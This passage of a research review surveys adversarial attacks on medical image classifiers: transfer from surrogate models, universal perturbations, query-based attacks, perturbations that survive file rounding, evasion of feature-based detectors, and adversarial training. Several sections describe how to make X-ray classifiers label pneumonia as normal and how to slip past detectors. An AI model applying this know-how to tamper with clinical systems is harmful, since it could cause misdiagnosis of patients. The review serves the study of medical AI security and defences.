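Without the target's gradients, an attacker can't run DeepFool or the fast gradient sign method on it directly. The attacker can instead compute a perturbation on a surrogate model and try it on the target, build a universal perturbation that works on many images, or send altered images to the target and learn from its outputs.

### Why the smallest perturbation may not transfer

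DeepFool stops just past the surrogate's decision boundary, which may not be far enough to cross the target's.

The four-pixel classifier from earlier sections can serve as a surrogate. Its lead for "pneumonia" has the weights (1, −2, 3, −1) and equals 0.8 for the example image. Suppose the target has the weights (2, −1, 3, −1) and a constant that also gives this image a lead of 0.8. The two boundaries are equally far from the image, but the angle between them is 21 degrees.

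| Perturbation computed on the surrogate | L2 norm | Surrogate's lead | Target's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| DeepFool with 2% overshoot | 0.211 | −0.016 | 0.038 |
| Signed step, ε = 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

DeepFool's perturbation fools the surrogate but not the target. To reach the target's boundary, it would have to be 7% longer than the surrogate's minimum. If the angle between the two models' gradients were θ, it would have to be 1/cos θ times as long, which is twice as long at 60 degrees and nearly six times as long at 80. The fast gradient sign method takes a larger step than the surrogate requires, large enough to cross the target's boundary too.

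Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, cite earlier evidence that the decision boundaries of real networks are closer to each other, on average, than to the images. A perturbation that goes well past one network's boundary will therefore probably cross another's too, but a margin of 2% leaves little room for any difference between the boundaries.

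The skin-lesion experiment by Paschali and colleagues fits this account. The ranges below cover the experiment's three surrogate models. The team also tested Gaussian noise that left the images about as similar to the originals as the attacks did.

| Target | Unaltered | Gaussian noise | Signed step | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 81% | 76% | 41% to 45% | 70% to 77% |
| MobileNet | 80% | 65% | 21% to 34% | 67% to 73% |

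On MobileNet, DeepFool's perturbations did less damage than random noise. On Inception-v3, DeepFool and a saliency-map attack, which changes only the most influential pixels, lowered accuracy from 71% to 70% on average.

The paper doesn't report the perturbations' norms, so the experiment can't separate the effect of their size from that of their direction. Scaling DeepFool's perturbations to the same norm as those from the signed gradient step would separate the two. If they then transferred equally well, their small size would be the only reason they had transferred less well before.

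### What the surrogate has to share with the target

Early medical tests of transfer favored the attacker because, as Bortsova and colleagues point out, the surrogate was trained on exactly the same images as the target. In Finlayson and colleagues' limited-access test, where accuracy on fundus photographs fell to 0.01%, the surrogate also had the same architecture as the target and had started from ImageNet weights.

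Bortsova and colleagues varied these conditions on three tasks: detecting diabetic eye disease in 88,702 fundus photographs, identifying 14 findings in 112,120 chest X-rays, and detecting cancer spread in 327,680 small images of lymph node tissue. They used the Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 architectures. The attacker could not query the target.

The researchers first looked for the largest perturbation that was still subtle, and chose an ε of 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 2.6 grey levels. Changes of this size were almost invisible in fundus and tissue images but faintly visible in X-rays. They judged this themselves by comparing images side by side, and they recommend a blinded test with medical experts.

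At this ε, FGSM lowered the AUROC on fundus photographs from 0.86 to 0.44 for networks not pretrained on ImageNet, while PGD lowered it only to 0.56. The two attacks did about equally well on the other tasks. Recomputing the gradient usually helps when the attacker has full access to the target, but here PGD's extra steps fitted the perturbation to the surrogate instead. Randomly shuffling the positions of the same pixel changes barely affected the AUROC, so the damage came from their pattern and not merely from noise.

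The next table shows the effect of pre-training on ImageNet. The figures are AUROCs, averaged over two attacks (the signed step and PGD) and the two architectures. Every network had the same medical training images.

| Target | Surrogate | Fundus | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Pre-trained | Pre-trained, same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
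| Pre-trained | Pre-trained, different architecture | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Pre-trained | Not pre-trained, same architecture | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Not pre-trained | No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Not pre-trained | Not pre-trained, same architecture | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Not pre-trained | Not pre-trained, different architecture | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

On fundus photographs, attacks crafted on a pre-trained surrogate completely fooled a pre-trained target of the same architecture. Attacks from a randomly initialized surrogate lowered the same target's AUROC only from 0.94 to 0.80. Pre-training also helped when the architectures differed, so identical starting weights can't fully explain the effect. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that networks keep some of the features they learned from photographs during pre-training, which brings their decision boundaries closer together.

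Lymph node images showed the opposite effect, and pre-training hadn't improved accuracy on them either. The team takes this as support for their explanation, since a network that gains little from ImageNet may also keep little of what it learned there. That is reasonable, but three tasks are too few to establish the pattern.

They then gave the surrogate different training images from the same collection. None of these networks was pre-trained.

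| Surrogate's training images | Architecture | Fundus | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same as the target's | Same | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Different, equally many | Same | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different, half as many | Same | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Different, equally many | Different | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different, half as many | Different | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

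An attacker who has to guess the architecture and find other training images does far less damage. Even the last row may overstate the attacker's success, because the surrogate's images still came from the same source as the target's. A real attacker might have scans from another hospital with different equipment.

Pre-training can offset much of this disadvantage. In a further test, the targets learned from only a tenth of the images, about 3,900 fundus photographs, while the surrogates learned from about 39,000 others. When both were pre-trained, the fundus AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.13 if their architectures matched and to 0.45 if they didn't. Without pre-training it fell only from 0.61 to 0.60, but that classifier performed poorly even before the attack. The lymph node result is more informative because the classifier was useful without pre-training, and its AUROC fell only from 0.81 to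 0.78.

These results are relevant to the claim by Ma and colleagues that medical classifiers are especially easy to attack. Bortsova and colleagues reply that when attackers had limited access, perturbations became visible before they did the most damage. They also warn against comparing tasks at the same ε, because a change that people can't see in a fundus photograph may be noticeable in an X-ray.

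### LatAtk and perturbations inside the lesion

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LatAtk*, try to improve transfer by confining the perturbation to the lesion, on which most networks should rely. A segmentation network marks the lesion, and another network, the generator, produces a perturbation within it. The generator learns by attacking a surrogate, with three terms in its loss:

- The classification term rewards a wrong label.
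- The activation term rewards changes to the surrogate's class activation map, which shows the areas that most support the correct label.
- The texture term penalises changes in the pattern of lighter and darker pixels around each point.

Once trained, the generator needs only one forward pass per image. Li and colleagues tested the attack on HAM10000 dermoscopy images and on 3,662 fundus photographs, using VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet and Inception-v3 as both surrogates and targets. They ran each task with its original classes and again with two classes. The table averages the success rates over the 12 surrogate-target pairs with different architectures. MI-FGSM repeats the signed gradient step with momentum, which carries part of each gradient over to later steps. SMIA is an earlier attack for medical images.

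| Attack | Skin, 7 classes | Skin, 2 classes | Fundus, 5 classes | Fundus, 2 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed step | 19% | 23% | 78% | 81% |
| PGD | 23% | 34% | 80% | 76% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 25% | 16% | 74% | 81% |
| MI-FGSM | 35% | 35% | 73% | 83% |
| SMIA | 20% | 36% | 84% | 81% |
| LatAtk | 57% | 38% | 90% | 87% |

LatAtk has the highest average in every column, but its lead is large only on skin images with seven classes. With two classes, it beats SMIA by less than two percentage points.

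In the table, Carlini and Wagner's attack, which minimises the perturbation as DeepFool does, transferred slightly better than PGD in one skin test and much worse in the other. A small perturbation can therefore hinder transfer, but it isn't the only factor.

The figures warrant caution. The paper gives the perturbation limit as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another, which would be about 3 or 26 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Its success rate excludes images the surrogate misclassified before the attack but includes those the target alone misclassified. The seven-class skin classifiers misclassified 9% to 13% of unaltered images, so these errors could account for a good part of the signed step's 19% success rate.

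The results for VMI-FGSM, one of the rival attacks, are also implausible. It adjusts each gradient using gradients at nearby points, so its perturbations should depend on the surrogate. But on skin images with two classes, it succeeded against ResNet50 exactly 27.61% of the time with each of the three surrogates, and its results against every other target were also identical across surrogates. This looks like an error, so I have left the attack out of the table.

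Li and colleagues report results on fundus images but don't explain how the segmentation network, which learned from outlines of skin lesions, finds lesions in a retina.

### Adversarially trained surrogates

The surrogate's training can also affect transfer. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same architectures on ImageNet. They used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, including convolutional networks and vision transformers.

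Their attack averages the gradient over 20 copies of the image, ranging from nearly black to full brightness, and adds momentum. They applied it to 2,000 photographs with ε set to 16 grey levels. The table gives the targets' average accuracy under attack, so a lower figure means the attack transfers better.

| Surrogate | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
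| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarially trained surrogates worked better than ordinary ones against both ordinary and adversarially trained targets. The difference was greater for adversarially trained targets, which were easier to fool with these surrogates than ordinary targets were. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads different networks to rely on similar features, so that they share weaknesses.

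If this holds for medical images, an attacker could benefit from the same training that hospitals use for protection. But the experiment used everyday photographs and a fairly large ε, so it doesn't establish that this holds for medical images. Bortsova and colleagues' lymph node results show that an effect can even reverse from one type of image to another.

### 3,500 configurations without medical training

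The 2026 study by Curl and colleagues contains the largest set of transfer tests on medical images, covering 3,500 combinations of dataset, perturbation budget, attack, surrogate and target. The targets were four convolutional networks and three vision transformers, and each surrogate came from the same family as its target.

Attacks with limited access had reported success rates of 75.5% to 79.0% against convolutional networks and 91.4% to 92.8% against transformers. Raising the perturbation budget ε sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255, made almost no difference to these rates.

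In Bortsova and colleagues' tests, where the networks had learned the medical task, the signed gradient step's effect on fundus photographs at first grew steadily with ε. The AUROC fell from 0.56 at about 1.3 grey levels to 0.32 at about 5. Curl and colleagues' networks, by contrast, had ImageNet weights and no medical fine-tuning, and their success rates include labels that were already wrong before the attack, so those rates don't measure attacks on working medical classifiers.

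The same flaw undermines the conclusion that perturbations transfer more reliably between transformers than between convolutional networks. On CheXpert, for example, attacks on the transformers had a 100% success rate with both full and limited access, as one would expect if the transformers never gave a correct label even before the attack.

One comparison seems to depend less on the missing training. An ensemble attack reached 92.3% with limited access, while the other attacks reached about 81%. But according to its description, the ensemble attack combines gradients from all the surrogates in a family, and those networks were also the targets. It therefore appears to have used the target's own gradients, which would make it a full-access attack.

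### Building a universal perturbation from DeepFool steps

A universal perturbation is computed before the attack. The attacker can then apply it to a new image with a single addition, without gradients or queries.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built the first ones by accumulating DeepFool steps. They start with a pattern v of zero, set a limit on its norm, and go through a set of images one at a time:

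1. Add v to the image. If the label changes, go on to the next image.
2. Otherwise, run DeepFool from x + v to find a small extra perturbation that changes the label.
3. Add that perturbation to v.
4. If v is now over the limit, replace it with the nearest pattern within the limit.

They repeat the whole pass until v changes the labels of enough images.

Suppose image A changes its label once its first pixel rises by 0.3, and image B once its second pixel rises by 0.4. Starting from (0, 0), the step for A gives v = (0.3, 0), and the step for B then gives (0.3, 0.4), which has an L2 norm of 0.5 and changes both labels. If the norm were limited to 0.45, the last operation would shrink v to (0.27, 0.36), which changes neither label. All the steps count toward the same limit, so DeepFool's small steps help here, although they can be a disadvantage in transfer.

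Patterns limited to 10 grey levels and computed from 10,000 ImageNet photographs changed the labels of 78% to 94% of new photographs, depending on the network. A pattern computed from only 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, still changed over 30% of labels on GoogLeNet. Patterns computed on one network also changed 39% to 74% of labels when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied them to another.

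### Universal perturbations on skin, retinal and chest images

Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, tested this kind of attack on three tasks:

- dermoscopy images with seven types of skin lesion
- optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section, with four classes
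- chest X-rays labelled as pneumonia or normal

They fine-tuned seven ImageNet architectures for each task. In the procedure above, they replaced DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method, which needs less computation and can target a chosen class. They had full access to the networks while building the patterns.

They limited the pattern's L2 norm to 4% of the average image's norm for skin and chest images and 6% for OCT. This is a root mean square change of about 3 to 7 grey levels, which they describe as almost imperceptible. It is several times larger than the single grey level that was enough for Ma and colleagues' image-specific attacks.

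The patterns changed 88% to 95% of labels on skin images, 50% to 73% on OCT scans and 49% to 82% on X-rays. Random patterns of the same size changed at most 17%, 1.4% and 7%, respectively.

The X-ray results were lowest on VGG16 and VGG19, at about 50%, because the pattern pushed most images into one class. In a linear classifier with two classes, a fixed pattern changes the difference between the class scores by the same amount in every image. It can make pneumonia look normal or normal chests look diseased, but not both. Half the test X-rays showed pneumonia, so such a pattern could change at most about half the labels. A pattern can exceed 50%, as it did on the other five architectures, only by exploiting the curvature of the decision boundary.

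Pushing every image towards one class is therefore easier, and the targeted results support this. With half the norm, a single pattern made the networks label 95% to 98% of X-rays "normal", which is the only kind of error an attacker needs to hide disease. Another pattern with the same norm made them label 92% to 95% "pneumonia".

These patterns transferred poorly. Those built on Inception-v3 changed about 45% of labels on other architectures for skin images, 10% for X-rays and 2% for OCT scans, where a random pattern did almost as well. Hirano and colleagues suggest that transfer may depend on colour images and many classes, as in ImageNet. Their three datasets fit this idea but differ in too many other ways to test it.

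An attacker may not need medical images to build a universal perturbation. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, generated such perturbations from everyday photographs and used them for untargeted and targeted attacks on medical networks initialized with weights learned on natural images. Keeping medical images private would therefore not be enough to prevent these attacks.

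### Universal perturbations from output scores

*Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification* (Koga and Takemoto, 2021) describes an attack that does not need gradients. The attack starts with a blank pattern and makes a random change to it. It adds the new pattern to a set of images, sends them to the classifier, and sums the classifier's confidence in its original labels. If the total falls, the attack keeps the change. If not, it tries the opposite change, and then picks another at random. The changes are smooth waves across the image instead of single pixels, because single-pixel changes have little effect on large images.

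The table compares their results with Hirano and colleagues' full-access results on the same networks. It uses the L2 norm for skin images and X-rays and the L-infinity norm for OCT scans, where the score-based attack had a larger perturbation limit (8%, against 6% for the full-access attack).

| Images | Network | Full access | Scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Inception-v3 | 92% | 79% |
| Skin | ResNet50 | 92% | 72% |
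| Skin | VGG16 | 88% | 77% |
| OCT | Inception-v3 | 74% | 45% |
| OCT | ResNet50 | 75% | 69% |
| OCT | VGG16 | 75% | 75% |
| Chest X-ray | Inception-v3 | 82% | 42% |
| Chest X-ray | ResNet50 | 73% | 52% |
| Chest X-ray | VGG16 | 50% | 50% |

On X-rays, the score-based patterns mostly made the classifiers label every image "pneumonia", so their success rate never got far past 50%. Hiding pneumonia was harder and less reliable with scores alone, though it was easy with full access to the model. A score-based pattern aimed at "normal" succeeded on 97% of X-rays with VGG16, but on only 67% with Inception-v3 and 54% with ResNet50, compared with 54% and 58% respectively for random patterns.

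The search also takes a very large number of queries. It used 200 X-rays, 800 OCT scans or 1,000 skin images, and ran for up to 5,000 iterations. Each iteration sends the whole set once or twice, so a full search takes 1 to 2 million queries for X-rays and 5 to 10 million for skin images. The attacker builds the pattern only once, which keeps the number of queries per attacked image low, and Koga and Takemoto argue that the total is therefore not much of a problem. However, the target still has to answer millions of queries without anyone blocking them.

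Building the patterns from fewer images takes less work. On skin images, patterns built from 100 images still changed over half of the labels on Inception-v3 and VGG16, but only about 30% on ResNet50.

### Querying the target for one image

An attacker who needs to alter only one image can use fewer queries. Attacks that rely on the target's scores usually try random changes and keep those that lower the correct class's score, because estimating the gradient one pixel value at a time would take over 150,000 queries for a 224 by 224 colour image. Koga and Takemoto's attack uses this kind of random search, as does AutoAttack's Square Attack, which stops at 5,000 queries.

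Labels give less information, because a small change usually leaves the label as it was. A label-only attack therefore begins with an image that the target already mislabels, such as a very noisy version of the original, and moves it closer to the original. Many such attacks repeat three operations:

1. Search along the line between the two images for the point where the label changes. Halving the interval ten times locates it to within about a thousandth of the line's length.
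2. Make many small random changes at that point. Add up the changes that give a wrong label and subtract those that don't. The result points roughly across the boundary.
3. Use this direction to choose a new path towards the original image.

The second operation uses most of the queries. If the boundary is locally flat, 100 random changes in 150,528 dimensions give a direction whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.02. That is eight times the cosine for a typical random direction, but still a poor estimate. With 10,000 changes, the cosine rises to about 0.2.

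Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack, the first label-only attack of this kind, takes random steps instead of estimating a direction. According to Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, the attack needed more than 100,000 queries to find minimal perturbations reliably on large datasets such as ImageNet. Later attacks have cut this to roughly 100 to 10,000.

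The number of queries may not be the best measure of cost. About half the queries in a typical label-only attack return the original label, and Salmani and colleagues point out that these can be the risky ones. In their example, repeated detections by an explicit-image filter get the attacker's account suspended. They reduced the total cost by up to 40% in some settings by choosing test points more likely to get the wrong label.

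An attacker can also build universal perturbations by querying the target directly, without a surrogate, as *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020) describes.

There is little evidence on how these attacks perform on medical images. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tested ten attacks on chest X-ray networks in 2018, including score-based and label-only ones, but more efficient methods have appeared since. Koga and Takemoto leave the label-only case to future work. The query counts above come from everyday photographs, and attacking a two-class medical classifier could take more or fewer queries.

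### Results by level of access

The table covers only networks trained on medical images, so it excludes the rates from Curl and colleagues. The measures and perturbation limits differ between rows.

| What the attacker had | Attack | Images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained surrogate | Signed step (Paschali and colleagues) | Skin | MobileNet accuracy from 80% to 21–34% |
| Separately trained surrogate | DeepFool (Paschali and colleagues) | Skin | MobileNet accuracy from 80% to 67–73% |
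| Surrogate with the same architecture, training images and pre-training | Signed step and PGD, averaged (Bortsova and colleagues) | Fundus | AUROC from 0.94 to 0.00 |
| | | Chest X-ray | AUROC from 0.78 to 0.31 |
| | | Lymph node | AUROC from 0.87 to 0.61 |
| Surrogate with a different architecture and half as many images, all different; no pre-training | Signed step and PGD, averaged (Bortsova and colleagues) | Fundus | AUROC from 0.86 to 0.80 |
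| | | Chest X-ray | AUROC from 0.75 to 0.69 |
| | | Lymph node | AUROC from 0.87 to 0.71 |
| Surrogate with a different architecture | LatAtk (Li and colleagues) | Skin, 7 classes | 57% success |
| | | Fundus, 5 classes | 90% success |
| Full access while building the pattern, none while using it | Universal perturbation, L2 (Hirano and colleagues) | Skin | 88–95% of labels changed |
| | | OCT | 50–73% |
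| | | Chest X-ray | 49–82% |
| Full access to a different architecture only | Universal perturbation, L2 (Hirano and colleagues) | Skin | About 45% of labels changed |
| | | OCT | About 2% |
| | | Chest X-ray | About 10% |
| Output scores, with up to millions of queries | Universal perturbation (Koga and Takemoto) | Skin, L2 | 72–79% of labels changed |
| | | OCT, L-infinity | 45–75% |
| | | Chest X-ray, L2 | 42–52% |

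## Detection, defence and image handling in medical systems

A perturbation that fools a classifier in an experiment won't necessarily cause a wrong diagnosis. Someone has to get the altered image into the clinical software, and the perturbation has to survive any later processing. The hospital may also use a detector for altered images or a classifier that resists attack, and a clinician may look at the image.

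### Where someone could alter an image

A scan typically travels from the scanner over the hospital's network to an archive, and from there to the diagnostic software. The software crops, resizes and rescales the image before the classifier processes it.

| Where the image is altered | Who could do it | What the perturbation must survive |
|---|---|---|
| At the clinic that takes the image | An employee | Saving, compression and resizing |
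| On the network or in the archive | An intruder or an employee | Conversion and resizing |
| Inside the diagnostic software | Someone who controls the software | Little or nothing |

Most laboratory attacks correspond to the last row. Ma and colleagues, for example, cropped their images to 224 by 224 pixels and rescaled them before adding the perturbation, so no later processing could weaken it.

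Suggested motives for attacking medical systems include committing insurance fraud, claiming false reimbursements and causing misdiagnoses. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* adds false referrals and inappropriate prescriptions. These are possible motives, not reports of real cases. Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024), in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, call their own scenarios hypothetical.

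Anyone who can change files in an archive could also swap two patients' scans or edit a report. An adversarial perturbation is harder to notice, because the scan still looks like the right patient's and still shows the disease.

### Rounding, compression and resizing

The file format determines whether a very small perturbation survives when an image is saved. An 8-bit file would lose most of DeepFool's average perturbation for GoogLeNet, but a 12-bit file would keep it, because it can hold the finer values that many X-ray and CT machines record. The table is based on an assumed change of 0.00095 to every pixel, which is 0.0019 times an average pixel value of 0.5.

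| File format | One step | Half a step | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (256 levels) | 0.0039 | 0.0020 | 0.24 steps |
| 12-bit (4,096 levels) | 0.00024 | 0.00012 | 3.9 steps |

In the 12-bit file, a pixel at level 2,056 would move to 2,059.9 and round to 2,060. This calculation is only illustrative, because a real perturbation changes some pixels much more than others.

It also matters whether the image is altered before or after conversion to 8 bits. If someone alters a 12-bit X-ray and the diagnostic software then converts it, the original pixel values can lie anywhere between two 8-bit levels. Shifting every pixel by 0.24 of an 8-bit step pushes about 24% of them across a rounding threshold, and those pixels change by a full step. The average change is still 0.24 steps in the intended direction, so much of the effect on the classifier's scores could survive.

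Rounding also affects some of the smallest perturbations in the medical studies. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues made a pathology classifier fail at an ε of 0.0015, or 0.38 grey levels on an 8-bit scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1. If the original values were whole grey levels, saving the altered tile in an 8-bit format would round every pixel back to its original value.

Research on everyday images treats the rounding of pixel values as a practical problem. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) warns that recent attacks make changes so small that rounding strongly affects them. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that rounding can restore the correct label, which makes some comparisons of minimal perturbations less useful.

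Attackers can account for rounding, however. Carlini and Wagner used a search to repair their rounded images, which succeeded every time, and they note that rounding rarely affects the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.1. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to choose which way to round each pixel.

Resizing can weaken a perturbation by averaging neighbouring pixels. If software replaces each block of four pixels with their mean, two increases and two equal decreases cancel out, but four equal increases raise the mean by the full amount. An attacker who knows the resizing method can include it in the gradient calculation. Yao, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, list JPEG compression among the defences that attackers can wholly or partly bypass by adapting to them.

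### Detecting attacked images

A detector tries to flag attacked images so that the classifier's answer can be ignored. Ma and colleagues tested four detectors that use the classifier's features, the values that its internal layers compute for an image:

- **Kernel density** measures how close the image's features are to those of training images in the same class.
- **Local intrinsic dimensionality** uses the distances to an image's nearest neighbours at each layer.
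- **Deep features** go straight into a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.
- **Quantised features**, a coarser version of the deep features, go into a support vector machine.

The detectors were trained on one set of clean and attacked images and tested on another. The table shows the AUROC, which here is the probability that a detector gives a random attacked image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one.

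| Detector | Fundus, signed step | Fundus, PGD | X-ray, signed step | X-ray, PGD | Dermoscopy, signed step | Dermoscopy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Deep features | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Quantised features | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

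Results for the basic iterative method and Carlini and Wagner's attack were similar to those for PGD. Ma and colleagues say that such detectors often score below 0.80 against some attacks on natural images. They suggest that medical images produce simple features covering a small area, so any distortion stands out. The perturbations also shifted the network's attention from the lesion to irrelevant parts of the image.

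They report perfect scores even when they trained a detector on one attack and tested it on another. But they took the training and test examples from the same set of images, so the detector may have partly memorised those images.

A detector with a high AUROC can still be impractical. Suppose attackers alter one image in 10,000, and a detector catches 99% of the altered images but flags 1% of clean ones. In a million images, it would catch 99 attacks and raise 9,999 false alarms.

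The 2023 comparison tested five detectors on lung CT, mammograms and brain MRI. Two were neural networks that took the image as input, and three were simpler classifiers that used features from a DenseNet. The team trained all five on clean images and images attacked with the basic iterative method. The table gives each detector's accuracy at telling clean images from attacked ones at ε = 0.004 (about one grey level), where guessing would score about 50%.

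| Detector | CT, signed step | CT, iterative | Mammogram, signed step | Mammogram, iterative | MRI, signed step | MRI, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 99.3% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| DenseNet | 99.0% | 98.4% | 99.7% | 98.7% | 90.0% | 75.8% |
| Logistic regression | 95.1% | 87.6% | 70.4% | 69.8% | 95.1% | 87.0% |
| Random forest | 93.9% | 81.2% | 58.8% | 61.7% | 96.5% | 70.9% |
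| Support vector machine | 93.5% | 86.9% | 67.9% | 68.7% | 84.1% | 81.3% |

No detector was best on all three kinds of image. ResNet made no errors on mammograms but did worst on MRI scans attacked with the fast gradient sign method.

Detection was more reliable at larger values of ε than at very small ones. The comparison presents this as less worrying because small perturbations also do less damage. That was true of its own VGG16 classifiers, but Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' pathology network failed at less than half the ε in the table.

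Both studies included iterated attacks as well as the single signed step. Neither tested an attacker who was trying to avoid detection.

### Attacks that evade detectors

An attacker can fool the classifier while keeping its internal features looking normal. Yao and colleagues tested this on fundus photographs and chest X-rays with an L-infinity limit of 1/256. The table gives each detector's AUROC against the ordinary basic iterative method and against their version, which also keeps the features looking normal.

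| Detector | Fundus, ordinary | Fundus, evasive | X-ray, ordinary | X-ray, evasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.99 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Support vector machine | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Neural network | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.32 |

The evasive attack still fooled the classifier on 99.5% of fundus photographs and 90.9% of X-rays. The kernel density detector, if set to wrongly flag 10% of clean fundus photographs, would catch only 20.5% of the evasive attacks, compared with 96.8% of the ordinary ones.

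Some of these detectors' scores still carried information about which images had been attacked. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features are from the average, so an AUROC of 0.00 means that every attacked X-ray scored as closer to the average than every clean one. A detector that also flagged images unusually close to the average would catch this attack, at least until the attacker adapted.

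The attacker in these tests knew the classifier's parameters but nothing specific about the detector, according to *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023), a longer version of the study. The paper also reports that the method works on brain CT volumes.

Yao and colleagues also tried attacks that each targeted a single detector. On fundus photographs, an attack on the kernel density detector lowered its AUROC to 0.52, close to chance, but the neural network detector still scored 0.95 against the same attack. A similar attack on the local intrinsic dimensionality detector left that detector's AUROC at 0.93. Combining different detectors could therefore help against an attack designed for only one of them.

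Evasion was harder when the attacker knew the classifier's architecture but not its weights. With a perturbation limit of 4/256, the basic iterative method fooled a ResNet-50 on 83.2% of fundus photographs, while the evasive version fooled it on 68.2%.

Yao and colleagues attribute their success to the same sensitivity that makes ordinary attacks easy to detect. When they tried to maximise the average activation in a late layer, it rose from 0.375 to 2.05 for fundus photographs but only from 0.19 to 0.26 for CIFAR-10 images. Features that move this easily can become obvious outliers, but an attacker can also move them back into the normal range.

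Newer detectors may be harder to evade. *Medical Aegis* (2021) reports an AUROC above 0.90 against most attacks, even when the attacker knew the detector's strategy and parameters. The detector's developers chose the attacks, so an independent attempt to break it would be stronger evidence.

### Adversarial training on medical images

Unlike a detector, an adversarially trained classifier doesn't have to recognise an attack. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, trained networks on five MedMNIST datasets with the loss

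loss(x, y) + 5 · D(x, x + r).

The first term penalises errors on the clean image. The second term contains D, which measures how much the network's predictions change when PGD adds a perturbation r of at most 4/255. The table compares their results on tissue images with Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' results for a ResNet on two cancer tasks.

| Task and measure | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, adversarial training |
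|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue type, accuracy averaged over classes | 88.6% | 76.1% | about 0% | 57% |
| Kidney cancer, AUROC | 0.960 | 0.954 | 0.429 | 0.932 |
| Stomach cancer, AUROC | 0.782 | 0.754 | 0.000 | 0.595 |

The tissue test used AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, while the cancer tests used PGD at only ε = 0.0015, so the table can't show which training method worked better. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on kidney tiles and found that adversarial training protected the network only against small perturbations. Training cut the attack's success rate from 48.7% to 6.9% at ε = 0.0015, but at ε = 0.1 the attack succeeded on 62% of tiles.

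Mouton and colleagues explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images by showing that networks use real but fragile patterns in medical images. They altered each training image so that a network mistook it for a randomly chosen class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the images looked unchanged but mislabelled. They trained a second network on this set and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images. It reached 59% accuracy on tissue images, where guessing would give 11%. The second network must have learned patterns that small perturbations can change but that also help to identify real tissue. Adversarial training discourages a network from using these patterns, so it becomes less accurate on clean images.

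Adversarial training can still help with everyday image problems. Mouton and colleagues tested their networks on images altered by noise, blur, JPEG compression and other effects. Average accuracy on the altered retinal OCT scans rose from 27.7% with ordinary training to 60.9% with adversarial training, but accuracy on clean scans fell from 82.9% to 72.6%. Pneumonia X-rays were the only dataset without such an improvement. All the images were 32 by 32 pixels, so the trade-off may differ at clinical resolution.

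Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, found a similar loss at 224 by 224 pixels. Adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 96.9% to 89.9% on chest X-rays and from 95.2% to 88.7% on OCT scans. On attacked images, adversarially trained networks outperformed ordinary ones by more than 60 percentage points for X-rays and more than 46 for OCT scans. The attack was PGD with 20 steps, which is stronger than the single-step fast gradient sign method but less thorough than AutoAttack.

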